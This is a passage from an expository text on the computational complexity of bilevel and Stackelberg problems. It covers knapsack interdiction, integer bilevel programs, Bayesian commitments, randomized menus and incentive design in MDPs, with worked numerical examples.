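Published tests show no single size at which solvers fail. *BilevelJuMP.jl* (2022), a paper on a modelling package, compares five solvers on test problems grouped by size. With the big-M encoding, all five solved the three problems in the smallest group in under a second. Of the six problems in the next group, they finished only the first. On the last of the six, four solvers reported gaps of 330 to 952 per cent between their best solution and the bound they had proved on the optimum, and the fifth did not report one. Yet one solver finished a problem from the largest group in 12 seconds. The encoding also matters a great deal. With a different one, the first problem in the smallest group took between 17 and 447 seconds.

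Times vary just as much among problems of the same type. *A Branch-and-Cut Algorithm for Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization Problems* (2021) tests a family of problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. With the same settings, one problem took 0.39 seconds and 146 branching steps, while another took 116 seconds and more than 55,000 steps. Solvers should become easier to compare with BOBILib, a large shared library of test problems that Thürauf and colleagues released in 2025, according to *Improving Directions in Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization* (2025). For now, a designer with a few dozen agent constraints has a reasonable chance of finding a provably optimal scheme, but usually has to run the solver to learn whether it can find one.

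## When the agent's own problem is hard to solve or check

The hardness proofs in the previous section use agents whose own problem is easy, so the designer can test any single scheme by computing the agent's response. If the agent's problem is itself hard, such as packing a lorry or scheduling a factory, the designer can no longer test a scheme efficiently, and her problem usually moves up from NP to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

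### Checking one penalty

Suppose the designer has fixed a penalty and predicts that the agent will respond with $y_0$. To confirm the prediction, she has to show that no other response gives the agent more. For a small MDP this is easy. Solving the agent's linear program gives a number $V(s)$ for each state, and the designer checks that

$$V(s) \ \ge\ \mathcal{R}(s,a) - p(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

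for every state $s$ and action $a$. If all these inequalities hold, no policy can earn more than $V(s)$ from state $s$. With twenty states and three actions, 60 inequalities cover all 3.5 billion policies. The multipliers from the previous section do the same job for any agent that solves a linear program.

Nobody knows of a comparable shortcut for an agent that solves Knapsack. Deciding whether a predicted response is the agent's best one is coNP-complete. The designer can prove a prediction wrong by finding a better packing and adding up its weights and values, but a correct prediction may have no proof much shorter than a search through the packings.

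### The second level

If no efficient algorithm computes the agent's best response, the designer's question still has the form given in the first section. She must decide whether there is a penalty, and a response $y_0$ worth at least $t$ to her, such that for every response $y$ the agent does at least as well with $y_0$ as with $y$. The pessimistic version has the same form but also requires every response that ties with $y_0$ for the agent to be worth at least $t$ to the designer.

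A question like this belongs to the second level only if some adequate penalty is short enough to write down, which is not obvious when penalties are real numbers. Grüne, Henke and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Stackelberg Pricing Games*, prove that short penalties suffice when the agent chooses a set of items, some of which the designer prices. Once the target response is fixed, each alternative response adds one linear inequality on the prices. There may be exponentially many inequalities, but each has short coefficients, so if any prices work, some working prices fit in at most $16n^3L$ bits, where $n$ is the number of items and $L$ is the length of the longest number in the inequalities.

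Finding prices is easier when the target is fixed. If no prices work, a small set of inequalities, at most one more than the number of prices, rules them all out and serves as a short proof. The problem is therefore in coNP, like checking a single penalty. Poss and colleagues found the same pattern in robust optimization. When the first side chooses real numbers and the second chooses whole numbers, the problem is coNP-complete. When both choose whole numbers, it is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. In pricing, the additional difficulty comes from having to choose the target as well.

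*Proximity-based approximation algorithms for integer bilevel programs* (2024) explains that, unless NP equals the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a second-level problem, even with a subroutine that solves NP-complete problems instantly. The designer might have to call the subroutine exponentially many times or on an exponentially large problem. For the same reason, converting her problem into a mixed-integer linear program, as solvers do when the agent's problem is linear, could require exponentially many variables or constraints.

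Grüne and colleagues proved that pricing is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when the agent's problem is any of more than 50 NP-complete problems, including Knapsack and the travelling salesman problem. This holds even when prices cannot be negative or exceed what an item is worth to the agent.

### Blocking items in a knapsack

In an interdiction problem, the designer forbids some of the agent's options to make the agent do as badly as possible. Forbidding an option amounts to putting an unlimited fine on it. Researchers use such problems to find weak points in power grids and to plan operations against smuggling. In knapsack interdiction, each item has a weight, a value and a blocking cost. The designer must decide whether she can block items within a budget so that every packing of the rest is worth less than some target.

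*A simple (2+ε)-approximation for knapsack interdiction* (Weninger, 2026) gives a family of small instances. In one of them, the agent can carry a weight of 6 and the designer has a budget of 2 for blocking items. Item 1 has value 5, weight 6 and blocking cost 2. Items 2 and 3 each have value 4, weight 4 and blocking cost 1.

| Items blocked | Agent's best packing | Its value | Value if the agent could split items |
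|---|---|---|---|
| None | Item 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Item 2 | Item 1 | 5 | 5.67 |
| Items 2 and 3 | Item 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Item 1 | Item 2 or item 3 | 4 | 6 |

The designer should block item 1, because the agent cannot fit both items 2 and 3. A designer who simplifies the agent's problem by assuming the agent can split items would block items 2 and 3 instead, and the agent would get 5. In larger instances from the same family, this simplification leaves the agent with almost twice as much as the best blocking set does.

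With three items, the designer can check every case by hand. With 50 items that cost 1 each to block and a budget of 10, she has about 10 billion sets of ten to consider. Blocking any one of these sets leaves the agent 40 items, which have about a trillion subsets.

Caprara and colleagues proved that knapsack interdiction is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. *On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) proved that it remains so even when blocking any item uses the same amount of the designer's budget. The reduction starts from a logical formula in which the designer sets some variables and the agent sets the others. Each of the designer's variables has one item for "true" and one for "false". She blocks one, and the remaining item determines whether the variable is true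 or false. The agent can then reach the target value exactly when it can set its own variables to make the formula true.

Interdiction is easier when the agent looks for a shortest path or a maximum flow through a network. Efficient algorithms solve both problems, so the designer can check a blocking set quickly. Her own problem is therefore in NP, and it is usually NP-complete.

### Programs in whole numbers

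Many combinatorial problems are linear programs whose variables must be whole numbers. Jeroslow showed in 1985 that the bilevel version is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when every variable is 0 or 1. The problem is at least as hard when the variables can be any whole numbers, but nobody had proved that this general version belongs to the second level, because an optimal solution might have had too many digits to write down.

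Sugishita and Carvalho closed this gap in July 2026. Their proof uses a test set, which is a finite list of moves for the agent's problem. A response is optimal exactly when no move on the list leads to a better allowed response. The list may be exponentially long, but each move has few digits, so they can divide the designer's feasible set into pieces whose inequalities all have short coefficients. It follows that if an optimal solution exists, there is one with polynomially many digits.

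They also identified which restrictions make the problem easier. Each table entry gives the class for which the decision version is complete, except that P means it can be solved in polynomial time.

| What is fixed | Any whole numbers | Whole numbers from 0 up | Only 0 or 1 | Real numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Second level | Second level | Second level | NP |
| Number of designer variables | Second level | Second level | P with an NP subroutine | NP |
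| Number of agent variables | NP | NP | NP | P |
| Number of agent constraints | NP | Second level | Second level | P |
| Total number of variables | P | P | P | P |

"P with an NP subroutine" is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could call a perfect SAT solver. A designer with a fixed number $k$ of yes-or-no settings faces a problem in this class, because she can try all $2^k$ combinations and use the solver to find the agent's response to each.

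A single designer variable is enough for second-level hardness if it can be any whole number. The agent reads the number in binary, and each digit sets one variable of a formula. The number 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so it sets three variables to true, false and true.

Fixing the number of agent variables brings the problem down to NP because the agent's problem then becomes easy. Fixing the number of agent constraints helps less. Even one constraint, the weight limit in knapsack, is enough for second-level hardness if the variables cannot be negative. But if every coefficient is also −1, 0 or 1, the problem drops to NP. It also drops to NP when the agent's constraints are totally unimodular, a property of many network problems that lets an ordinary linear program find a whole-number solution.

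The results extend to prices. In the hardness proof, the designer chooses a string $s$ of zeros and ones, and the agent chooses a copy $\bar{s}$, further yes-or-no values $t$, and a value $v$ of 0 or 1. It may choose $v = 1$ only if $\bar{s}$ and $t$ together satisfy a given formula. The agent maximizes

$$\sum_i (4s_i - 2)\,\bar{s}_i + v.$$

Setting $\bar{s}_i = 1$ earns the agent 2 if $s_i = 1$ and loses it 2 if $s_i = 0$. The agent copies $s$ exactly, because any mistake in the copy loses it 2, while $v$ is worth at most 1. It then gets the extra 1 if some $t$ satisfies the formula. The designer can prevent this exactly when there is an $s$ such that every $t$ makes the formula false. This question has second-level form, even though the rewards and penalties are only 2 and −2.

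### More than two levels

A regulator may set fines for a firm that in turn sets bonuses for its staff. Jeroslow also studied such chains when each player solves a linear program. He proved that the problem with $k$ players is hard for level $k-1$ of the polynomial hierarchy, in which level one is NP and each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Sugishita and Carvalho (2026), in *Decision Problems in Multilevel Linear Programming*, proved that the problem also belongs to that level, so it is complete for it. The last player in a linear chain adds no level because an algorithm can compute its response efficiently. If some variables must be 0 or 1, the problem with $k$ players is complete for level $k$. Three players who solve linear programs therefore make a problem as hard as two who solve whole-number programs.

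Even deciding whether a solution exists can be hard. *Price of Coupling in Multilevel Linear Programming* (2026) considers chains in which all variables are bounded and no player's requirements depend on later players' choices. For these chains, deciding whether a feasible solution exists takes polynomial time with up to four players, but is complete for level $k-1$ with five or more.

Interdiction moves up a level in the polynomial hierarchy when a defender can protect parts of the system before the attack. Boggio Tomasaz and colleagues show that this moves shortest-path interdiction to the second level and knapsack interdiction to the third.

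### Worlds described by facts

Engineers can list the states of a system that has only twenty, but they usually describe larger systems by facts that can be true or false and actions that change them. Thirty such facts give more than a billion states. Even if the agent's linear program is polynomial in the number of states, it is exponential in the length of this description.

*On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* (Behnke and Steinmetz, 2024) analyses a two-player model of this kind that researchers have applied to computer security. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before a player can take it, and effects, which make facts true or false. The designer first carries out a sequence of actions, such as closing ports on a network. From the resulting state, the agent looks for the lowest-cost sequence of its own actions that reaches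 its goal. The designer wants to make the goal impossible to reach, or at least costly.

In general this problem is PSPACE-complete, and so is the agent's planning problem on its own. Plans can be exponentially long, but a program that explores the designer's plans has to store only the current state. It also needs only a polynomial amount of memory to test whether the agent can still reach its goal. The hardness proof gives the designer no actions, so all its difficulty comes from checking whether the agent can reach its goal.

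When plans are limited to polynomial length, the agent's problem is NP-complete and the designer's is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The designer could translate her task into an ordinary planning problem and use an existing planner, but unless NP equals the second level, any efficient translation sometimes makes the plans exponentially longer.

As with linear programs, the designer's problem can be hard even when the agent's is easy. Suppose each action changes only one fact, and its preconditions can require facts to be true but not false. The agent can then decide efficiently whether its goal is reachable, but deciding whether the designer can make it unreachable is NP-complete. Both questions are easy if actions have no preconditions.

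Costs can make even this last case hard. Suppose the designer can close three gates at costs of 6, 5 and 5, and the agent must pay 10, 8 and 8 to reopen them. With a budget of 10, she should close the two cheaper gates, which costs the agent 16. The agent must reopen every closed gate, so it has nothing to work out, but the designer faces the knapsack example from the first section. Behnke and Steinmetz prove that her problem is NP-complete by translating knapsack into it in this way.

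Some two-level games are harder still. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that games with several objectives can be NEXPTIME-complete. For problems in NEXPTIME, even the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long.

### Agents that cannot find their best response

An agent with an NP-hard problem may not find its best response either. If it settles for a worse one, the designer may be solving a harder problem than she needs to. *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization* (2022) describes an agent that falls back on a heuristic, a quick method with no guarantee of finding the optimum, and a designer who may not know which heuristic it uses.

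If the designer does know the agent's heuristic, and it runs in polynomial time, she can check a penalty by running the heuristic herself. Her problem is then in NP, although it may still be NP-hard. But the resulting penalty depends on the heuristic. In the knapsack instance above, suppose the agent always takes the item with the most value per unit of weight first. With nothing blocked, it takes item 2 or 3, has no room for anything else and ends up with a value of 4, so the designer seems to have no reason to spend her budget. But if the agent also compares its packing with the most valuable single item, it will find item 1 and get 5.

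The agent's task is also easier than the designer's. The agent needs only one good response to one penalty, and doesn't have to prove that it is optimal. The designer has to rule out better responses for every penalty she seriously considers.

Instead of predicting the response, the designer can prove a bound that covers all of them. In knapsack interdiction, she can pick any number $\alpha \ge 0$ as an imaginary price per unit of weight. If $C$ is the weight limit and item $i$ has value $v_i$ and weight $w_i$, every packing of the unblocked items is worth at most

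$$\alpha C + \sum_{i \text{ not blocked}} \max(0,\ v_i - \alpha w_i).$$

This gives 5 with items 2 and 3 blocked and $\alpha = 5/6$, so no agent can get more than 5, however good its algorithm. The best available bound with item 1 blocked is 6, at $\alpha = 1$, although the true maximum is 4. A designer who relies on the bound would therefore block items 2 and 3. The resulting limit of 5 is one unit higher than the 4 she could have achieved, but she can check it in a few lines.

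Weninger's algorithm searches for the blocking set with the lowest bound, and its result is never worse than about twice the optimum. The algorithm doesn't compute the agent's response, which is NP-hard to find, but the guarantee holds whatever the response is. The standard rounding method for Knapsack rounds relative to the most valuable item, which is too coarse if the designer blocks that item. Weninger instead rounds relative to a guess at the optimal value and corrects the guess by binary search. On standard test problems, the results were on average within 0.4 per cent of the optimum, and the algorithm was over 20 times faster than a leading exact solver. Exact solvers also handle many instances with up to 500 items quickly, but they still fail on some, such as those in which every item's value equals its weight.

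In interdiction, the designer wants the agent to do badly, so the agent's mistakes can only help her, but they can hurt her when their interests conflict only in part. In the route example, penalties of 4.5 on A and 3.5 on B put C ahead by 0.5. An agent that accepts any route within 1 of its best could still take A, which the designer values at −5. To prevent this, she has to raise the penalties above 5 on A and 4 on B.

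*Robust Bilevel Optimization for Near-Optimal Lower-Level Solutions* (2019) calls this kind of protection near-optimal robustness. Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2020), in *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems*, proved that under fairly general conditions it leaves the designer's problem in the same complexity class. The designer has to find the response that is worst for her among all those within a tolerance $\delta$ of the agent's best. This is the agent's problem with a different objective and one extra constraint, so it is usually about as hard as the original. It may be harder if the original is a network problem that is easy only because of its special structure, since the extra constraint may destroy that structure. The designer also has to choose $\delta$, and an agent using a heuristic with no guarantee may choose a response outside any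 tolerance she picks.

### What "capable" means in these theorems

These theorems assume that the agent always finds an exact best response to whatever the designer does, with no limit on computing time. An ordinary computer can do this when the agent's problem is a linear program or a small MDP. In general Stackelberg planning, the agent would have to solve PSPACE-complete problems, which no known machine can do efficiently.

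In other respects the agent is limited. It chooses only from the set $Y$, all of which the designer knows, and it cannot change the penalties, conceal its choice or do anything else the model leaves out. A bound that covers every response in $Y$ remains valid however much the agent's algorithm improves, while a penalty tuned to a particular heuristic may stop working after the first upgrade. Neither protects the designer against responses outside $Y$, such as a driver taking a lane past the school that is missing from her map.

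## Committing in advance against a known agent and against an unknown one

In the previous section, the designer's problem was hard because the agent's best response was hard to compute. If the agent instead picks from a short list, a designer who knows what the agent wants can find her best scheme efficiently. But if she knows only that the agent is one of several types, each with its own rewards, her problem is NP-hard again, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee her more than a small share of the best value.

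### One linear program for each response

A Stackelberg commitment is a strategy that the designer fixes and reveals before the agent chooses. The strategy may be random. For example, an inspectorate can announce that it will visit a site on 30 per cent of days without saying which days. The announced probabilities change what each response is worth to the agent, much as penalties do.

Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala use a small example in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*. Each cell gives the designer's payoff first and the agent's second.

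| | Agent plays L | Agent plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Designer plays U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Designer plays D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both sides move at once, U is better for the designer whatever the agent does. The agent therefore expects U and plays L, and the designer gets 2. If she commits to D, the agent switches to R and she gets 3. She can do better by committing to play D with probability $q$. The agent then gets $1-q$ from L and $q$ from R, so it is willing to play R once $q$ reaches one half. If it plays R, the designer gets $4(1-q) + 3q = 4 - q$, which is 3.5 at $q = 1/2$. The agent is indifferent there, so 3.5 is the optimistic value, which assumes the agent breaks ties in her favor. A pessimistic designer can play D slightly more than half the time and get as close to 3.5 as she likes.

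Conitzer and Sandholm gave a general algorithm in 2006. Let $x_i$ be the probability of the designer's action $i$, and let $d(i,j)$ and $r(i,j)$ be the two sides' payoffs when the agent responds with $j$. For each response $j$, the designer solves

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_i x_i\, d(i,j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i\, r(i,j) \ge \sum_i x_i\, r(i,j') \ \text{ for every } j', \qquad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

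This linear program finds the best commitment among those that make $j$ a best response. The designer solves one program per response and keeps the best result. In the example, the program gives 2 for L and 3.5 for R. A program has no solution if its response is never best for the agent. In the first section, the designer similarly tried each of the three routes as a target, but looked for penalties instead of probabilities.

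Committing to a mixture of actions never hurts the designer. In a Nash equilibrium of the game with simultaneous moves, each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, so she can commit to her equilibrium strategy and do at least as well. She can do worse if she has to commit to a single action, as in matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match, the other wins if they differ, and a player who reveals her coin always loses. Commitment also makes the computation easier. Finding the Nash equilibrium that is best for a given player is NP-hard even with two players, whereas the best commitment can be found by solving one linear program for each of the agent's possible responses.

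### Long lists and extra players

An agent that attacks 10 sites out of 100 has about 17 trillion possible responses, so the designer cannot solve a linear program for each one. The single-price problem in the section on bilevel linear programs was hard for a similar reason. The agent there solved a linear program that could have exponentially many corners, each a possible response.

In security games, the designer is a defender who allocates patrols against an attacker who picks a target, and she is often the one with a long list of options. If she has ten patrols for 100 sites and the attacker picks one site, 100 linear programs are enough, but each has 17 trillion variables, one per deployment. When any patrol can guard any site, she can avoid this by choosing only the probability that each site is covered. These are 100 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to at most 10, and every such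 set of numbers corresponds to some random deployment. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) lists compact coverage representations of this kind among the standard tools for security games. This method can fail when patrols have to follow routes past several sites, because some sets of coverage probabilities then match no possible schedule.

Adding a third player makes the problem hard even when every list is short. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is NP-hard to find the best mixture for a first player when a second player then commits to a mixture and a third responds. They reduce from balanced vertex cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether half the vertices of a graph can touch every edge. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) adapts the proof to a model with payments.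 The first two players have the same payoffs, and each has one action per vertex. The third player has replies that hurt the first two if the first leaves an edge uncovered, or if the two together give some vertex too little probability. The first two do well only if the first mixes evenly over a balanced cover and the second mixes evenly over the remaining vertices.

The problem is also NP-hard when two agents respond to the designer simultaneously, even if she has only one action and so chooses only the payments. The hard part is finding the equilibrium between the agents that is best for her.

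Private recommendations remove this difficulty. The designer draws an outcome at random, plays her own part of it and tells each agent only what that agent should do. She chooses the probabilities of the outcomes so that each agent does best by complying if the others comply. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that a single linear program finds the best such scheme, with payments, for any number of agents. The problem is linear because its variables are the probabilities of whole outcomes. If the players randomized separately, the probability of each outcome would be a product of several unknowns, which is not linear. But the program needs one variable per outcome, and 20 agents with two actions each already produce about a million outcomes.

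### One commitment for several types

Suppose now that there is one agent, which may be any of $\tau$ types. The designer knows what each type wants and how likely each type is, but she has to commit to a mixture before learning which type she faces. A mixture that deters one type may attract another.

The previous algorithm would need a target response for every type at once. Ten responses and three types give 1,000 combinations, each requiring a linear program, and 20 types give $10^{20}$. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this Bayesian version is NP-hard, and Letchford and colleagues showed limits on how closely any efficient algorithm can approximate the optimum.

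Their proof uses independent sets, which are sets of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. For each of the graph's $n$ vertices there is one agent type and one designer action, and all types are equally likely. The agent has two responses, A and B. The designer gets 1 from A and 0 from B. The payoffs of type $v$ are:

| Designer's action | Type $v$ gets from A | Type $v$ gets from B |
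|---|---|---|
| $v$ | $n$ | 1 |
| A neighbour of $v$ | 0 | $1 + n^2$ |
| Any other vertex | 0 | 1 |

Response B always gives at least 1, so type $v$ chooses A only if the designer plays $v$ with probability at least $1/n$. Any neighbour of $v$ then gets at least $1 + n$ from B and at most $n$ from A, so it chooses B. The types choosing A therefore form an independent set. Conversely, if the designer mixes evenly over an independent set of $k$ vertices, each of the $k$ corresponding types gets $n/k$ from A and 1 from B, and chooses A. So her best value is the size of the largest independent set divided by $n$.

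In a graph with three vertices in a row, with edges from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, the designer can play 1 and 3 with probability 1/2 each. Types 1 and 3 then get 1.5 from A and choose it, while type 2 gets 10 from B and chooses that. The designer's value is 2/3, and no single commitment can do better.

Because large independent sets are extremely hard to approximate, Letchford and colleagues conclude that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of $\tau^{1-\varepsilon}$ of the optimum, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$. If the designer's payoffs are never negative, a crude method guarantees a factor of $\tau$. The designer finds the best commitment against each type separately, tests all $\tau$ of them against the full mix of types and keeps the best. At least one type contributes $1/\tau$ or more of the optimal value, and the commitment designed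 for that type does at least as well against it as the optimal commitment does. With 100 types, this method guarantees only 1 per cent of the optimum.

The problem is hard only when the designer has many actions and the agent has many possible types. If the designer has only two actions, her commitment is a single probability. As that probability rises from 0 to 1, a type with ten responses changes its choice at most nine times. A hundred such types therefore divide the range into at most 901 intervals, and she can find the best point in each.

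If the designer doesn't know how likely each agent type is, she may want the commitment that maximizes her payoff against the type that is worst for her. Letchford and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor for this problem unless P = NP. They translate a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables into a game in which the designer has two actions per variable, "true" and "false". She gets 0 if the agent plays a particular response A and 1 otherwise.

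- Each variable has a type that plays A if the variable's two actions together have a probability above $1/n$.
- Each clause has a type that plays A unless one of the clause's literals has a probability of at least $1/n$.

If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the designer can play the $n$ corresponding actions with probability $1/n$ each and get 1 against every type. If she instead spreads her probability over all $2n$ actions, no literal reaches probability $1/n$ and every clause type plays A. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, she gets 0 against some type whatever strategy she commits to. An algorithm that could distinguish an optimum of 1 from an optimum of 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT.

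A designer may also have only a rough idea of each payoff. Suppose she chooses between actions U and D, and gets 1 if the agent fails to match her action and 0 if it matches. The agent gets between 1 and 2 for matching U and, independently, between 1 and 2 for matching D. If she plays U less than a third of the time, the agent is certain to try to match D, and she gets at most 1/3. Her best commitment is to play each action half the time, which guarantees her 1/2. Letchford and colleagues show that with more actions, finding the best guarantee is NP-hard. They leave open whether it can be approximated.

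### Offering a menu

A single commitment has to serve every type, so the designer might instead ask the agent for its type and offer a different mixture for each answer. Gan, Han and colleagues (2024) proved in *Generalized Principal-Agency* that such a menu is just as hard to approximate as a single commitment. The agent may lie about its type, which limits what the designer can achieve. In the graph example, the designer can get type 1 to choose A only by offering it a mixture that includes action 1 at least a third of the time. Type 2 can then get at least 4 by claiming to be type 1 and choosing B, but never more than 3 by choosing A. The designer therefore cannot do better than 2/3 with a plain menu either.

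The problem becomes easy if the designer may also randomize over which mixture she offers and recommend a response to go with it. The agent reports a type, the designer draws a mixture and a recommendation, and the agent sees both before it responds. In the graph example, the following menu works:

| Reported type | Chance of this offer | Designer's mixture | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
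| 1 | 100% | Action 1 at 90%, action 2 at 10% | A |
| 3 | 100% | Action 3 at 90%, action 2 at 10% | A |
| 2 | 10% | Action 2 | A |
| 2 | 90% | Actions 1 and 3 at 50% each | B |

Type 2 expects $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.3$ if it is honest and 9.1 if it claims to be type 1 or 3. Type 1 expects 2.7 if it is honest, 2.35 if it claims to be type 2, and 1.9 if it claims to be type 3. Type 3 is symmetric to type 1. No type gains by lying, and each recommendation is the agent's best response to the mixture it sees. Types 1 and 3 always choose A and type 2 chooses it a tenth of the time, so the designer gets 0.7 instead of 2/3.

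Gan and colleagues show how to compute the best menu of this kind in polynomial time. One mixture $x^{a,\theta}$ for each reported type $\theta$ and recommended response $a$ is enough. If $\pi(a;\theta)$ is the probability of that recommendation, all the expected payoffs depend on products of $\pi$ and $x$. The algorithm replaces each product by a new variable $z^{a,\theta} = \pi(a;\theta)\,x^{a,\theta}$, in which payoffs are linear. Honesty then requires, for every pair of types $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

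$$\sum_a r_\theta(z^{a,\theta}, a)\ \ge\ \sum_a \max_{a'}\ r_\theta(z^{a,\theta'}, a'),$$

where $r_\theta(z, a)$ is what type $\theta$ gets from response $a$, weighted by the probability of the offer. The right-hand side allows a liar to ignore the recommendation. For Stackelberg commitments, the whole problem becomes a linear program. The designer of a plain menu has to settle which response each type will give, which is a choice among exponentially many combinations. Here each type can give several responses with different probabilities, so that choice disappears.

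The same pattern holds for contracts, in which the designer pays the agent according to results. The best single contract and the best plain menu of contracts are both NP-hard to approximate to better than some constant factor, while randomized menus are easy to optimize. The best randomized menu may require infinitely large payments, in which case Gan and colleagues' algorithm finds a menu with finite payments that comes as close to the optimum as required.

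The efficient version requires more of both parties. A regulator, for example, would have to let firms declare their type and then choose an inspection regime at random, and the firms would have to trust that the random choice was fair.

### Bonuses tied to outcomes

Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the designer commit to payments as well as to a strategy. She can promise to pay the agent a given amount if a given outcome occurs, but she cannot fine it. A bonus of 4 on one response affects the agent's choice in the same way as a fine of 4 on every other response. In the route example, a bonus of a little over 4 on C has the same effect as fines totalling a little over 7 on A and B. The costs differ, because the designer has to pay the bonus, whereas the agent never pays fines on routes it avoids.

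One of their examples needs both tools. The agent's responses are in the rows this time, and the designer's payoff again comes first:

| Agent's response | Designer plays Top | Designer plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Left | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Middle | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| Right | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The designer gains only if the outcome is (Bottom, Left). She commits to play Top a third of the time and Bottom two thirds, and promises to pay the agent 1 if that outcome occurs. Each of the agent's responses is then worth 2/3 to it, and it picks Left, which gives the designer $-1/3 + 2/3 \times (2 - 1) = 1/3$. Without the payment, the agent prefers Right to Left unless she always plays Top, in which case she loses 1. With payments but no commitment to a strategy, she would always play Bottom, and would have to pay the agent 2 to choose Left, which is all she gains from the outcome.

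Against one known agent, the best combination of commitment and payment is easy to compute. If the designer commits to a single action, the bonus needed to induce a response is the difference between the agent's payoff from its favourite response and its payoff from that one. If she commits to a mixture of actions, she solves one linear program per response, as before, with the expected payment as an extra variable.

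Payments can also help her control a chain of players. Suppose a second player sees her commitment and makes its own before a third player acts, and all of them commit to single actions. She can promise the third player an enormous reward for doing whatever hurts the second player most, payable only if the second player disobeys her. The second player obeys, so she never has to pay. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use this threat to find her best commitment by solving one linear program per outcome. They left the case of four or more players open.

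Bonuses are computationally hard to set when the agent may be one of several types, even if the designer has only one action. Without payments, a designer who must commit to a single action can find the best one by trying them all. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that payments make the problem hard by reduction from the problem of a shop pricing several items for a customer who wants only one of them and whose valuations the shop does not know. Each item becomes a response that gives the designer a large amount $Z$ and gives the agent the item's value minus $Z$. A bonus of $Z - r$ then works like a price of $r$. For example, if $Z = 100$ and the customer values an item at 12, a price of 8 corresponds to a bonus of 92. The agent gets $-88 + 92 = 4$, which is the customer's saving, and the designer keeps $100 - 92 = 8$, which is the shop's revenue.

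The proof that this pricing problem is hard relies on an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, namely that not every problem in NP has, for every $\delta > 0$, a randomized algorithm that runs in time $2^{n^\delta}$. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not contradict this assumption, because the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm grows faster than $n^\delta$ for any $\delta$ below 1.

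### Steering an agent of unknown type through an MDP

Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020) study bonuses in an MDP in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*. The agent has one of several known reward functions, but the designer doesn't know which. At each step she offers a bonus for each action and pays only for the one the agent takes. The agent maximizes only its immediate reward plus the bonus, and it breaks ties against the designer, as in the pessimistic version. She wants the agent to reach a set of target states with the highest possible probability, whichever reward function it has, and she wants to do this at the lowest worst-case expected cost. They call this the behaviour modification problem.

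An adequate scheme is easy to find. The designer computes a policy that reaches the target with the highest probability. In each state $s$ she then offers, for the action $a$ that the policy prescribes,

$$\max_{\theta}\ \Bigl[\, \max_{a'} \mathcal{R}_\theta(s,a') - \mathcal{R}_\theta(s,a) \,\Bigr] + \varepsilon.$$

This is enough to persuade the type that is hardest to persuade in that state, so every type complies. But it may be far more than necessary.

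Suppose the agent has to do two jobs in a row. Type X needs a bonus of 2 for the first and 6 for the second, while type Y needs 6 and then 2. The simple scheme offers 6 each time, at a total cost of 12. Suppose also that the agent first passes through one of two doors into the same room, and that X prefers the left door and Y the right. A designer who notes which door the agent uses can offer exactly what its type requires, and pays only 8. (These figures leave out the small $\varepsilon$ that breaks ties.)

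Savas and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest scheme is PSPACE-hard when offers may depend on the whole history. They reduce from a version of SAT with alternating "there is" and "for every" quantifiers, closely following an earlier proof about MDPs in which the decision-maker cannot see the current state. Here the designer sees the state but not the agent's type, and each offer affects both what she pays and what she learns.

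If offers may depend only on the current state, the problem is NP-complete, even when every action has a deterministic outcome. In the example, both doors lead to the same room, so the designer cannot base her offers there on which door the agent used, and she must pay 12 again. If the doors led to different rooms, the state would show which door the agent chose, and she could pay 8. In the reductions, she may have to steer the agent so that its position reveals its type. The problem remains NP-complete if she may offer a bonus for only one action in each state, even when the agent's rewards do not vary between states.

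The problem is easy when one type needs at least as large a bonus as any other type for every action in every state. That type is then always the worst case, so learning the agent's type cannot lower the worst-case cost, and the designer can use linear programming to plan for that type alone. Similarly, she can solve the problem in polynomial time if she knows the agent's type and has no budget limit. With a limited budget, the problem is NP-hard even if she knows the type.

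The assumption that the agent is short-sighted matters because a type X that looked ahead could use the right-hand door, pass for type Y and collect 6 for a job it would have done for 2. Savas and colleagues show that an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead is no easier to steer than a short-sighted one.

An exact mixed-integer program can find the best offers among those that depend only on the current state. It uses one yes-or-no variable for every combination of state, action and type, so 50 states, four actions and ten types require 2,000 such variables. A faster method finds only a local optimum.

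### Learning about the agent from its choices

So far the designer has known what each possible type of agent wants. If she doesn't, she can try different commitments and watch how the agent responds. Letchford and colleagues assume that either a new agent arrives each round or the agent is short-sighted, so it has no reason to mislead her.

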